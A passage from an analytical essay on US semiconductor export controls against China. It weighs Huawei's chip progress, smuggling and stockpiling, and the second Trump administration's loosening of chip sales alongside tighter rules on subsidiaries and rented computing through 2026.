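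Huawei's earlier history is better evidence that the controls worked. In late 2018 only Huawei and Apple were selling phones with 7-nanometre processors, and TSMC made the chips for both. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Huawei had sold 240 million phones in 2019, but in early 2023 it hoped to sell only 30 million. The celebrated 2023 chip therefore returned Huawei to the manufacturing level it had used five years earlier. That looks like a real delay, but the 2020 controls caused most of it.

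A phone chip is also weak evidence that a country can make AI chips, because it can make enough phone processors and still be short of the larger chips and HBM that AI requires. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told lawmakers in June 2025 that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. But David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export.

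Other evidence points to leaks in the controls. CSIS cites investigations that found smuggling orders worth more than $100 million, some for complete servers. Welch and Schneider (2024) write in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* that Chinese companies had also stockpiled so much that the December 2024 rules may have been partly obsolete when they appeared.

Raimondo herself sounded doubtful about the controls by the end of 2024. On 2 December she presented the new rules as a way to impair China's ability to produce advanced technology. Later that month, in an interview with Ward and Fitch (2024), *Raimondo*, for The Wall Street Journal, she said that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that federal subsidies for American chipmaking mattered more than export controls. The two statements are compatible if the controls were only meant to buy time, but her claim in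 the press release was much stronger.

### Looser on chips, stricter on where they go

The second Trump administration has bargained with the controls, which makes Beijing's complaint about economic leverage more convincing for the period since 2025. In May 2025 the administration restricted chip design software in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths, then lifted the restrictions in July after Beijing agreed to resume some sales. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

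The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January, replacing the bureau's usual refusal of licenses with case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. This is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022, because it lets China buy better chips as long as the United States has even better ones.

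On 31 May 2026, BIS tightened the rules on Chinese companies abroad. Its new guidance says exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026). According to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, the Trump administration may itself have created this gap in the rules a year earlier. One industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through it.

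The newest rule, issued on 16 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power instead of buying chips. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. The rule also adds licence requirements for chip sales to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Four are in Southeast Asia and the fifth is Brazil, which extends the controls to the region Patrick now covers.
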